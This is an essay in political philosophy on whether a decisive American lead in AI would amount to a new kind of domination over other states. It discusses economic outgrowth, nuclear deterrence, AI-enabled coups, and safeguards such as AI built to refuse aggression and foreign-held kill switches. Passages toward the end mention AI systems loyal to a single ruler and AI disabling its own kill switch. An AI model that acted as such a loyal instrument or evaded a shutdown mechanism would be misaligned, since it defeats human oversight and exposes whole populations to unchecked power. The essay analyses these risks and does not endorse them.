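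Kramer's test case is a giant who could easily rule his neighbours but hates the thought of bullying anyone and goes to live alone in the hills. Kramer thinks the giant's existence does not make the neighbours less free if the chance that he will interfere is negligible. A republican who thinks the giant still dominates them has to explain what they have lost, since they do not flatter him, avoid him or think much about him.

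Pettit holds that a power that already exists is objectionable in itself, however unlikely its use. Someone who does not already share the republican view may see this as a restatement of it. The giant is a hard case, and people's intuitions about him differ.

The disagreement matters less in practice between states than it does in the story. Suppose a present power has a one-in-five chance each year of taking away a twentieth of what a weaker state can do, while a hegemon has a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of taking away everything. On these invented figures, the expected loss is the same, 1 percent a year. But hegemony by definition lasts, and over fifty years a yearly risk of 1 percent adds up to about 40 percent. A powerful state also gets a new government every few years, unlike the giant in the hills, who has one character for life. Even people who care only about likely interference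 therefore have reason to fear a lasting power whose present holder is harmless. Few governments could justify estimating that a hegemon's chance of abusing its power will stay negligible for decades.

### Looking others in the eye

Pettit accepts that domination comes in degrees, but he does not think a person's freedom is the sum of their undominated choices. The five kinds of variation on the 2024 list make the total very hard to calculate. Pettit also thinks a total would lose the old idea of the free citizen, who had the same standing as every other free citizen, whatever their differences in wealth or luck. Cicero wrote of liberty that "if it isn't equal throughout, it isn't liberty at all".

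Pettit therefore sets a threshold. People are free if they have adequate and equal protection in an adequate and equal range of choices, the basic liberties. He judges adequacy by the "eyeball test", which is met if people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference that comes from another's power to interfere. Pettit allows that one could in principle put numbers on the range and the level of protection, but thinks this intuitive test works perfectly well in practice.

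The test concerns the reasons people have, not how they feel or behave, since a timid person may cringe without good reason and a brave one may refuse to cringe despite having it. Iceland's defiance of Britain in the Cod Wars therefore does not prove that Iceland passed. Deference does not always prove failure either, since people may defer because they hope for a favour. A government that praises an American president in the hope of a trade deal has not shown that it is under American domination.

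When Pettit restated the test in 2026, he stressed that it does not require complete protection. People can pass even if others could impose trivial penalties on them. Law has to define the basic liberties, but it need not defend them in every case, because social norms or the prospect of ostracism may be enough to restrain the more powerful. This helps in applying the test to states, which have no world government to protect them. Malta could pass without an army that frightened Germany, so long as the treaties, the court and the reaction of other members gave Germany strong reasons not to coerce it. Nor would Malta need Germany's wealth or influence. In Pettit's domestic example, one citizen travels by private plane and another does not, yet both can be free persons with the same liberty to travel.

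Pettit's test is harder to apply when the people looking each other in the eye represent states, for two reasons. First, Pettit uses local standards to judge what counts as good reason for fear. A national society has fairly rich standards for how free citizens should treat one another, but diplomats have lived with vetoes and great-power privileges for so long that some deference may seem to them like ordinary prudence. If their standards decide the matter, a state could pass the test because everybody has stopped expecting better treatment.

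The other is that states have many more potential dominators of very different strength. Denmark can look Sweden in the eye, and for most of the past seventy-five years it could probably look at the United States without fearing for its territory. In January 2026 it had very good reason for fear. The United States had always had the military power to take Greenland, but the norms that had made using it unthinkable had weakened. One can conclude either that Denmark was adequately protected until then or that it never had been. Pettit's allowance for norms seems to permit both readings. The second fits the republican suspicion of goodwill better, unless something other than its own choice made the United States respect the norms.

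### Rank and standing

Kolodny, who objects to inferiority rather than domination, holds that inequalities of power are objectionable only when they are "untempered". As Pettit summarises the view, an inequality is tempered when it is brief, confined to a few contexts or restrictions, easy to escape, or governed by egalitarian rules, or when the parties are equals at some deeper level. For example, the chair of a town meeting can tell a neighbour to sit down, but this power covers only speaking at the meeting, lasts only that evening, and is governed by rules that the neighbour helped to make. An inequality with none of these tempering features comes close to bondage or caste.

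Most of this seems easy to apply to states. Germany's greater weight in the Council of the European Union is tempered, while B's power over Gädeke's imaginary dictatorship, A, is not. But Kolodny's theory can't be applied to states unchanged, because it covers only relations between individual people. He traces the complaint to the pecking orders of social animals, in which a state has no place, though its prime minister may. He also thinks it is a kind of category mistake to rank an individual below a collective body.

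One could restrict the complaint to individuals. A finance minister who has to flatter a foreign official has a real relationship with someone who outranks him, and may well resent it in the way Kolodny describes. This restriction leaves out most of the population, since a Jamaican teacher whose pay falls under a loan agreement never meets the people who set its terms. Kolodny also requires that someone exercise the power, welcome it or submit to it, so a hegemon whose power nobody had noticed would not subordinate anyone. One could instead use his tempering factors without his explanation of why they matter. They work well as a list of things that make unequal power less bad, but the explanation would have to come from another theory, such as Pettit's.

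Dorothea Gädeke's test for domination is social standing, which is easier to apply to states. Suppose a mugger pulls a gun on a woman in a park. Pettit counts this as domination, but Gädeke thinks it depends on the surrounding society. If the police would arrest the mugger and everyone would take the woman's side, he has a dangerous opportunity but no superior standing, so he does not dominate her. If the society tolerates the mugging of women and the police shrug when a woman complains, he does dominate her. He would keep his power even if a witness arrived, because it depends on many other people, whom Gädeke calls peripheral agents. They do not dominate the woman themselves, but their conduct sustains his power over her.

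The dollar system has many peripheral agents. The European banks that dropped their Iranian clients in 2018 did not dominate Iran, but American power over Iran's trade depended on their obedience. Taiwan in 1988 also fits her account better than Pettit's. It lacked a recognised status to appeal to, as well as weapons and allies. It had lost its UN seat in 1971, and few governments still recognised it as a state, so when American officials told it to close a reactor, it had hardly anyone to complain to.

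Gädeke doubts that a balance of deterrence ends domination. A woman who carries a gun in the sexist society may deter the mugger, but the gun doesn't give her equal standing. By that reasoning, a South Korean nuclear bomb would have changed what the United States could do without making the two countries equals. Gädeke also holds that where no effective institutions exist, their absence itself favours the forceful, so domination is widespread. That description doesn't fit relations between states exactly, because there are treaties and courts, but it fits them better than it fits a country with a working police force.

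On this account the important question is whether a power has such backing, and any harm its holder does with it is a further wrong. Gädeke applies the idea of domination directly to states, so her account avoids the kind of obstacle that Kolodny's theory presents. The difficulty is her assumption that no human being acquires lasting power over others unless third parties at least tacitly allow it. She sets aside the possibility of a deity or an alien too powerful for humans to control, but a state with a large enough lead in AI might need much less help from third parties than any state has so far.

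Rafeeq Hasan goes further than Gädeke. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he ties domination to unequal standing before laws, norms and customs, and denies that individuals as such ever dominate. Applied to states, this would direct the complaint at the rules that give five governments a permanent veto, or once gave Europeans in Siam their own courts, rather than at Washington or Paris. Anghie's history of sovereignty fits well with this view. But the view makes it harder to say what is wrong when a state breaks the rules, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary even though the UN Charter gave Hungary equal standing in law.

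### A scale with lines on it

Pettit uses both a scale and a threshold, and the two are compatible. As Beaumont (2019) explains in *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination*, the protection of people's choices varies in range and strength, and a person counts as free once that protection is broad and strong enough that others do not dominate them. People above the threshold can still differ in how much protection they have, as can people below it.

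The third premise therefore establishes less than it seems to, because a difference in degree between AI hegemony and the present order could still cross an important threshold. For example, if the American share of IMF votes fell from 16.5 to 14.9 percent, the United States would lose its veto over major decisions. To use the premise against the objection, a defender of AI hegemony has to show that the increase in domination would not cross such a threshold.

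Kenya has almost no defence against being cut off from the dollar, so it arguably fails the eyeball test already, in which case AI hegemony could not cause it to fail. France and Britain are more likely to pass the test now and so to have a status to lose. If failing the eyeball test were the whole objection to AI hegemony, the objection would be strongest for rich middle powers and would hardly apply to the states with the least protection, which is an awkward result for a theory whose main example is slavery.

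Republicans can avoid it by using the rest of the scale and saying that domination which is already wrong becomes worse as it grows more intense or spreads to more choices. They can also recognise a second threshold, further down, at which a state loses its remaining means of improving its position. Pettit's argument for a minimum does not rule this out. Kenya can still borrow from China when Western lenders ask too much, as Nkrumah used superpower rivalry to get his dam. A state with only one possible patron would not have that option, although the eyeball test alone would put it in the same class as Kenya.

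## Whether decisive AI superiority would differ in degree or in kind

Russia, Prussia and Austria took about a third of Poland's territory in 1772. Russia and Prussia took more in 1793, and in 1795 the three powers divided the rest. Like the first two partitions, the last one took territory, but it also abolished the Polish state, made the remaining Poles subjects of foreign monarchs, and left no Polish government that could try to reverse it.

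A change of degree can therefore also be a difference in kind, in three senses. It can create a *new sort of relation*, as when a neighbour becomes a ruler. It can cross a *threshold*, as when a state no longer passes the eyeball test or loses its last alternative patron. Or it can be *irreversible*, meaning that those who suffer it cannot undo it by their own efforts. Each can happen without the others. Russia could not recover Alaska after selling it in 1867, but the sale hardly changed Russia's standing. A state that starts to fear a rearmed neighbour has crossed a threshold, but it may cross back if it finds an ally.

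The reply's third premise is that AI hegemony would differ from the present order only in degree. It is false if AI hegemony would differ in any of these senses and the difference matters morally.

### What a decisive advantage would be

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses Nick Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He defines it as a lead in technology and other strengths that would allow complete world domination. The definition concerns what a state could do, so a state with such an advantage might still leave everyone alone, like the kindly slave-owner. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* proposes a more concrete test, under which a state would have the advantage if it could disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering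 unacceptable damage in return.

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, complained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the phrase conflates several different things. A state might be able to destroy another's missiles and still be unable to govern its people. For an argument about domination, the important question is whether other states would still have any way to make the leader stop. The leader has a *large lead* if its AI is far better than anyone else's but other states can still hurt the leader, do without it or withhold something it needs. It has a *decisive lead* if they have no way to make it stop. Which kind of lead AI would produce depends on how it affects what limits a hegemon now.

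### Goods, bases and skilled people

A hegemon needs other countries. The United States gets its chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and most of its advanced chips from Taiwan, and it has relied on foreign bases such as Keflavík in Iceland and Subic Bay in the Philippines. Forethought asks whether a country that led in AI could outgrow the others and stop needing them.

Countries have lately doubled their output about every thirty years, and when two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays the same. AI that could do both mental and physical work would let a country turn output into more labour, which would produce more output. Larger economies would then grow faster. In the simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so that

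Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant. Suppose one economy begins eight times as large as another, roughly the ratio of America's to Britain's. The formula eventually sends the larger economy to infinity. Halfway to that date it is 15 times as large as the smaller one, and nine-tenths of the way there it is 71 times as large. No real economy becomes infinite, but the model shows how a lead could widen without the leader taking anything from anyone.

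Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth so much, and its essay raises several objections to its own argument. One is that countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other three-quarters could outgrow it by trading among themselves. To avoid this, a leader would need more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies already have between them. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. (If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73 percent.)

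No country is self-sufficient either. Without trade, American engineers would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about printing circuits. Forethought imagines a break in trade that cuts everyone's output to a third. If output then doubled every year, it would recover in about nineteen months. Dependence on Dutch machines is therefore a strong restraint on a leader that expects ordinary growth, but a much weaker one if it expects explosive growth.

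Forethought takes the spread of technology more seriously as an obstacle. Other countries can copy what the leader had to discover. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services to foreign manufacturers, so a German factory with German workers might build the new robots, and each generation of robots would build the next there. To prevent this, Washington would have to stop American companies from making profitable sales. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to keep technology from spreading.

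American policy does not fit that description well. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, which made some countries rich long before others, and presents technology exports as one means to American dominance. Exports help other countries catch up, but much less if the exporter can still switch the technology off, as Washington did with Anthropic's models in June 2026.

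Forethought gives allies a reason to worry that they might not share in the winning bloc's growth. If 51 people out of a hundred can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. The essay suggests that a shared ideology might hold such a bloc together, and Britain would be relying on it to do so.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models when an early lead grows and when it fades. The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Sytsma gave the leader a head start of between three months and two years and ran the model thousands of times with different assumptions. After twenty years, the leader's income was at least a hundred times the follower's in 39 to 62 percent of runs, depending on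 the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. The two converged in about 20 percent of runs.

These are shares of runs, not probabilities, and they depend largely on one assumption. In 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, better AI helped the leader improve its AI faster. Sytsma drew the strength of this feedback evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, and any positive value makes a technological lead widen itself, so five-eighths of the draws assumed such feedback. Someone who expects copying to outpace self-improvement would choose another range and get far fewer runaway leads. Still, a runaway lead is possible in the model without extreme assumptions about everything else. Sytsma adds that even a hundredfold gap in income is not the same as power to coerce, and need not be permanent.

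### Nuclear retaliation

North Korea is the best evidence for Sytsma's distinction between wealth and coercive power. Winter-Levy says the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, yet they can rarely make it do anything it strongly opposes. A nuclear state can deter a much richer one if it has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive an attack to strike back.

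Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who gave the 80,000 Hours interview with Winter-Levy, describes three ways to defeat a nuclear deterrent. An attacker could destroy all the weapons before their owner fired them, cut the links between the owner's leaders and their forces, or shoot down the missiles in flight. AI might help with each. It could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and radar satellites to find submarines, and search satellite images for the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles. It could also find flaws in military networks and help interceptors distinguish warheads from decoys.

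Such an attack is difficult because it has to succeed almost completely. Suppose a state has ten submarines at sea and its enemy has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Even at 99 percent for each submarine, the chance that at least one escapes is about one in ten, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker also cannot rehearse the operation against the real targets.

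Defenders also have cheap countermeasures. They can play submarine recordings underwater, hang netting over roads or drive their missile trucks faster. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered retaliation if the government no longer exists. Missile defence is harder still. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over twenty years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

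In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that these obstacles are mostly a matter of money. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles more cheaply than the defender can stop them. A country with much better AI could automate the design and testing that make military hardware expensive. If its interceptors then cost $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the advantage would shift to the defender. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s the leading country might afford thousands of satellites to track submarines and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads, which would reduce expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make an attack easier for politicians to contemplate.

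The example requires a larger cost cut than the forecast behind it predicts. Pimpale expects AI to cut costs about tenfold, which would bring a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold cut. The accounts of two rocket companies that Pimpale uses suggest that even a tenfold cut would be difficult. Research, development and administration make up 49 to 69 percent of their spending, so if AI made all of this free, their costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. The rest would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and components. That is possible, because research and testing account for most of the price of many components, but it would require savings all along the supply chain.

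AI could also make weapons harder to find. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI may work as a "fog of war machine" because it improves deception as well as detection. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) thinks it is too early for an empirical answer. But he deals with AI for particular military tasks and sets aside the more general AI that would matter most to a would-be hegemon.

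An attacker might gain from better weapons even if they couldn't destroy all of a rival's warheads. American planners have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If a president thought AI could reduce the damage that far, American threats would become more believable and China might give way in more disputes. Many academics doubt this, because even a tenth of China's or Russia's warheads would devastate the United States. But if the planners are right, AI could weaken nuclear deterrence gradually, well before anyone could disarm a rival.

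In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will break the system that kept the superpowers from fighting. According to a LawAI commentary, the winner of the AI race will not "rule the world" if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact. This is true of the nine nuclear states but much less reassuring for the more than 180 countries without nuclear weapons. Those under a nuclear umbrella mostly rely on the United States, which could hardly protect them from itself. Surviving Chinese submarines would stop an American hegemon from conquering China, but they would do little for Portugal or Kenya unless China was prepared to risk war on their behalf.

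### Rival patrons

China can help other states in less dangerous ways, by buying their goods, lending them money and letting them download its AI models. Forethought's plan for middle powers depends on this. Under the plan, they would support the United States in return for guaranteed access to the best AI, and be ready to sell chips and chipmaking machines to China if Washington refuses.

States could lose this option without a war if China fell so far behind in AI that its help was no longer worth much. A state that needed protection against the newest cyberattacks could not get it from a supplier whose models could not detect them. The gap is not that wide now. The best Chinese models are good enough for most ordinary work, and China is still a huge market.

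Cooperation between the leaders could close the option too. Nkrumah got his dam because Washington and Moscow were rivals. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. That might make everyone safer, but if the two governments also agreed on which countries could have advanced AI, a third country could no longer turn to one when the other refused.

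### The cost of coercion

A state that coerces a weaker one usually loses trade, money or lives. If AI made the United States rich enough, the lost trade would hardly matter to it. Forethought's plan for middle powers includes a scenario in which the United States produces 99 percent of the world's output. The rest of the world combined would then have an economy about as large, relative to America's, as Portugal's is today.

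A hegemon could be far richer than its suppliers and still depend on them. ASML's sales are already tiny compared with American output, yet the United States cannot easily do without its products. To end that kind of dependence, a hegemon would need not only wealth but also AI that could find substitutes for what its suppliers make, and robots or factories that could produce those substitutes.

AI may reduce other drawbacks of coercion sooner. A government that uses drones loses fewer soldiers. One that can automatically monitor millions of payments and conversations can punish particular firms or officials without harming its own exporters. When foreigners were cut off from AI models in June 2026, Americans lost access too, and better identity checks would let the US government avoid that. None of this requires superintelligence, which suggests that a large lead could make coercion considerably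 easier even if it never became decisive.

### Officials and soldiers who can refuse

A hegemon has to persuade its own people to carry out its orders. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. AI systems loyal to a single leader could replace these people. The paper is about seizing power at home, but the argument also applies to power abroad. Officers can refuse to fire on foreign crowds, officials can leak plans, and voters can tire of a war that is killing their relatives. Weaker states have often benefited from such resistance, as Nicaragua did when the House of Representatives refused more military aid to the contras.

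No army has yet replaced its soldiers with machines, so the evidence here is mostly about incentives. Davidson and colleagues expect military competition to speed up automation and think a head of state might insist that military AI obey him. They also expect resistance from lawmakers and officers, who will want the systems to follow the law. AI companies might also refuse to cooperate. According to Forethought's middle-powers essay, the US government threatened to destroy Anthropic when the company insisted that its models not be used for legal mass surveillance.

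This change could make relations between states different in kind, because it would remove the need for third parties, on whom lasting power depends in Gädeke's account. The Soviet Union needed obedient tank crews to crush the Hungarian uprising, and the United States needs obedient banks to enforce its sanctions. A government that could coerce others using only machines would not need such third parties, so the weaker state would have nobody to win over.

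It would also make the hegemon's good character less reliable, because a small group that seized control of the leading country might inherit its power over all the others. Every state's safety would therefore depend on how secure that one country's constitution was.

### Time to respond

Rivals of past hegemons had years to arm or form alliances. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress becomes a usable advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes faster than states can adapt, there will be periods when the leader could act before the others are ready. The US Navy had a roughly similar advantage between the 1960s and the 1980s, when it was good at tracking Soviet submarines and the Soviet navy was slow to make them quieter. But the US Navy never came close to being able to destroy all the submarines.

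A very fast advance in AI could open a much larger gap, and the other states might not see it. Satellites can photograph a new missile-defence site, but not an improvement in how American computers analyse data that the United States already collects.

Sytsma's model suggests that delay makes it harder to stop a leader from pulling far ahead. He simulates followers that respond only once the leader's income is five times their own, for example by restricting its hardware supply. If a technological lead does not reinforce itself, the strongest response prevents a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the runs that would otherwise reach one. If it does, the same response prevents the gap in only 12 percent of such runs, and otherwise delays it by little more than a year. Acting earlier raises that 12 percent to about 25. The percentages depend on Sytsma's assumptions, but the general point is plausible.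 The Netherlands and Taiwan have the most leverage while the leader still needs their machines and chips, which is also when using it seems least urgent.

### Why superior force might not be enough

The United States had far better technology than North Vietnam or the Taliban and lost to both. Winter-Levy cites these wars as evidence that technological supremacy does not translate directly into political supremacy. In 1948, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union still blockaded West Berlin.

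These cases are good evidence that force often fails to create obedient governments, but weaker evidence that other states would be free of domination. American forces drove the Taliban from power within weeks in 2001 and kept them out of Kabul for twenty years, although they never managed to build a government that could survive alone. The United States left Vietnam and Afghanistan largely because Americans no longer thought the wars were worth the lives and money, and AI might reduce how much of either a war takes. A hegemon also might not want to govern other countries. Preventing a state from building certain weapons or joining certain alliances is much easier.

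American restraint during the nuclear monopoly is also hard to interpret. Leaders feared another war and doubted that the public would accept a surprise attack. They had few bombs and could not have been confident of a quick victory.

The spread of AI is a better reason to doubt that a lead would become decisive. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, and no government can recall a model that foreigners have downloaded. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that appeared to match the American frontier at a fraction of the cost. Leads in earlier technologies also faded. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a post accompanying Sytsma's report, notes that Britain lost its monopoly on machinery and the United States its dominance in semiconductors.

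A lead of a few months would matter more if AI were doing AI research than it does while progress is steady. If the leading project made five years of ordinary progress in six months, a rival six months behind would be five years of ordinary progress behind. The rival might still catch up later, but the leader would have had six months to use its advantage.

Rivals could also attack the project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one state made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually by bombing data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", on the model of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. According to Perry World House, they see it as the way to avoid a dangerous moment in which one power might launch a disarming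 strike.

Sabotage would give other states real power against the leader, but few states are capable of it (Kenya, for example, cannot threaten a data centre in Texas), and it works only for a while. Pimpale argues that even a great power would have to act before the leader had trained sufficiently capable AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* adds that cyberattacks become much harder against a country whose AI is further ahead. The same commenter thinks that even a small nation with a head start of years, or maybe months, could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked or blockaded it. That is a big condition, because a great power that believed the forecast would have good reason to do either.

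Together, these objections make a decisive lead look far from inevitable and considerably less likely than a large one. They do not show that a decisive lead would be harmless.

### Whether other states could undo it

Poland reappeared as a state in 1918, after 123 years, without having grown strong enough to defeat the three empires that had ruled it. Those empires had fought on opposite sides of the First World War, and all three had collapsed by its end. A single hegemon would have no equal to fight, so a state it dominated could not regain independence this way.

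Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* warns that countries without their own frontier AI may permanently lose the ability to compete in world markets and politics. This could happen without conquest, because a country whose companies earned little would have little to invest in catching up and little to offer anyone who might help. Forethought describes a more speculative way to make a lead permanent, in which a country claims most of the energy and materials in the solar system. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so that country could become richer than any rival confined to earth could ever be. Forethought thinks this is more likely to preserve existing dominance than to create it.

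Large powers have also collapsed from within, as the Soviet Union did in 1991. A hegemon that still depended on millions of people could collapse in the same way. Davidson and colleagues fear that AI might prevent this as well. Rulers who no longer needed human supporters could stay in power indefinitely, and AI systems could keep pursuing their aims far into the future.

The objection to AI hegemony holds if other states would have no means of ending it. It does not need proof that the hegemony would last forever, which nobody could give in advance for any political change. The hegemon might still choose to give up its power, but until it did, other states would be at its mercy, just as a slave is at his master's mercy even if the master may one day free him.

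Some irreversible changes are good, such as the eradication of smallpox, but irreversibility matters here because governments might be wrong about the hegemon's character or its constitution. Under the present order, states that misjudged the United States can look for other protectors and suppliers, as several European governments have been doing since 2025. If the hegemon had a decisive lead in AI, they would discover the mistake and have no way to act on it.

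### Machines that refuse and foreign kill switches

Forethought's plan for middle powers includes two safeguards against this danger. The United States could build its superintelligence to refuse ever to attack other states or interfere with their sovereignty. The country could still become as rich as it liked.

If the US government could retrain or replace the AI, the refusal would be self-restraint. It would be worth something, because retraining takes time and somebody might notice, but it would depend on American goodwill. Forethought accepts that a binding version would have to survive new laws, new AI systems and even an American attack on the data centres that ran it. The United States would be permanently handing over military and political power, which the author admits might seem insane to Americans. Other governments would also find a binding version very hard to verify, because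 they would need to know more than how the AI had been trained. Forethought compares the problem to predicting who would win a civil war.

A truly binding version would be an external check on the United States. But it would put the AI beyond anyone's control, so Sparrow's question about a friendly superintelligence would apply to every country, including the United States. Someone would also have to decide in advance what counts as crushing a state, because an AI that refused to bomb Lisbon might still help cut Portugal off from the world's payment systems.

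The other safeguard is a kill switch. If the United States withdrew access to its AI, its allies could destroy American data centres. Forethought credits the idea to the AI Futures Project and suggests putting the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space. A less destructive version might disable the chips instead. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security for AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. If several governments had to sign each renewal, they could stop the chips by refusing to sign. The center says today's versions would need to be harder to circumvent. If Washington alone issued the licences, the same technology would give it another chokepoint.

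A kill switch in foreign hands comes closer to what republican theorists want, because it would work whatever the American president intended. It would fail if the United States secretly built other data centres, if its AI found a way to disable the switch, or if the allies were too frightened of retaliation to use it. If any one of five allies could switch off American AI, each could blackmail the United States. If all five had to agree, Washington could block a shutdown by winning over just one. Requiring three of the five would reduce both dangers.

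Timing is again the main difficulty, because the United States would have little reason to accept a kill switch once it no longer needed its allies. Forethought therefore urges middle powers to press now for smaller measures, such as openness about how the government's AI systems are supposed to behave and a requirement that military AI obey international law. These measures would help outsiders see whether stronger commitments were real, though they would not be external checks on their own.

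### Two versions of AI hegemony

The table applies the five questions to the existing arrangements and to both versions of AI hegemony. The last two rows are forecasts.

| Arrangement | Choices it reaches | Can the holder act at will? | Cost to the holder | Exit | Counter-power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliances and nuclear umbrellas | Mainly defence, occasionally elections or territory | Largely, on whether to fight for an ally | Low against an isolated ally, high against one with rich friends | Usually peaceful, but ruinous for some | Bases, other allies, a few national arsenals |
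| The dollar | Trade and finance, and through them some laws | Presidents need a legal basis but easily find one | Low for small targets, very high for China or the EU | Many years | Substantial for China and the EU, almost none for small states |
| Chokepoints | Trade, alliances and defence | Wide discretion, with some review by courts | Lost customers and possible retaliation | Weeks for some software, years for chips | Rare earths, chipmaking machines |
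| Vetoes | Decisions of the Security Council | Yes | Criticism | Action outside the Council | Seven elected members, rival vetoes |
| AI hegemony with a large lead | Trade, defence, alliances and much economic policy | Largely, within the leader's own laws | Falling, but real while the leader needs others | Possible, with weaker AI or another patron | Supplies, nuclear weapons, sabotage, rivals |
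| AI hegemony with a decisive lead | Potentially all, including the form of government | Yes, unless its own institutions or AI prevent it | Little | None | None that is reliable |

The third premise fits a large lead fairly well, because such a lead would extend and strengthen familiar kinds of power. It could still push some states over a threshold. If Britain's hospitals and armed forces ran on AI that Washington could withdraw, Britain might no longer be able to look the United States in the eye, in Pettit's sense. But it could regain that standing by finding other suppliers or by threatening something the United States needed.

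A decisive AI lead would differ in kind from the domination in the existing order. Weaker states would lose exit and counter-power together, which would put them below the lower threshold, where a state has no means left of improving its position. That would matter even to Kenya, which may already fail the eyeball test. Weaker states would also be unable to reverse the change.

It is less clear whether the relation itself would be new. Hungary was in much the same position towards Moscow in 1956, and colonised peoples have been in worse ones. But some 200,000 Hungarians escaped to Austria, whereas a hegemon with a decisive lead in AI would have every country within its reach, including any that people might flee to. If machines also replaced the people whose obedience the hegemon needed, the relation would be new even compared with past empires.

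Some of the benefits that attract people to AI hegemony require decisive superiority. Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer its adversaries terms they could not refuse and to enforce nonproliferation on them. A leader that still feared Chinese missiles could bargain for this but not impose it. A defender who claims those benefits cannot also rely on the comparison with today's alliances and sanctions, because that comparison holds only while China can refuse.

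## Whether accepting some domination commits one to accepting more

As long as China can refuse American demands, AI hegemony might only be more of the domination states already live with. Those who tolerate the current order could then object to AI hegemony in principle only if the reply's fourth premise is false. That premise is that anyone who tolerates a condition has no principled objection to more of it. Taken literally, it is clearly too strong, but there is a better version.

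### A demand for consistency

Some allies and many small states have little defence against American power. Someone who supports NATO and accepts a world economy that runs on dollars therefore cannot consistently hold that no state should ever live under another's unchecked power, whatever it gets in return. They have to treat domination as a harm that benefits can outweigh, so they should consider the benefits of AI hegemony before rejecting it.

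This much of the premise is right. A defender can press further with a test from Bostrom and Ord's *Reversal Test* (2006), designed for debates about human enhancement. Many people think it would be bad to raise human intelligence, even by a safe method. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether it would be good to lower it. Those who think this would also be bad are claiming that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. Few points on a scale have that property, so these people need to explain why the present level is one of them. If they can't, they may prefer it only because they are used to it.

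For states, the matching question is whether less American power would be an improvement. Most republicans can say that it would, provided nobody worse took its place, so they never claimed that today's amount was ideal. They can tolerate the present order because replacing it would be expensive and dangerous. Bostrom and Ord accept that transition costs can justify keeping an existing arrangement. In their example, the United States might reasonably keep its old units of measurement even if the metric system is better. But they warn that status quo bias can also distort people's estimates of those costs.

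A critic who wants neither more American power nor less has more to explain. One explanation may be that most of the benefit comes from the first part of a protector's power. Suppose an alliance gives a state 30 units of benefit and 10 units of harm from domination. Closer dependence would raise the benefit to 40 and the harm to 30. Compared with having no protector, the state is 20 units better off with the alliance and would be only 10 better off with closer dependence, so it should accept the alliance and refuse closer dependence. Closer dependence would still be better than no protector, which is why a defender cannot justify hegemony just by comparing it with anarchy.

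The numbers are invented, but they show how a pro tanto wrong works. Accepting a little domination for some benefit does not settle how large a benefit would justify more domination. But a critic who gives this answer has to admit that a large enough benefit, such as preventing a nuclear war, might justify hegemony.

### Wage workers, servants and slaves

People have used the demand for consistency to defend far worse things than AI hegemony. In March 1858 James Henry Hammond, a South Carolina senator and slaveholder, told northern senators that their own manual labourers were "essentially slaves". In the speech, which became known as *The 'Mudsill' Theory*, he argued that the South hired its slaves for life and looked after them, while the North hired its workers by the day, paid them badly and left many to beg. By his reasoning, northerners who tolerated wage labour had no business condemning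 slavery.

Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered a similar argument in December 1850. Opponents of abolition often said that the Irish were worse off than American slaves. Famine was still killing people in Ireland, and Douglass did not play down their suffering, but he saw "no analogy between the two cases". An Irishman could emigrate, he argued, and Parliament would never pass a law to recapture fugitive Irishmen, as Congress had just done for fugitive slaves. An Irishman could also write, speak, hold meetings and petition at home, while a slave could do none of this. In terms of the five questions, these are differences in exit and counter-power, and Douglass was right that poverty, however terrible, is a different complaint from slavery.

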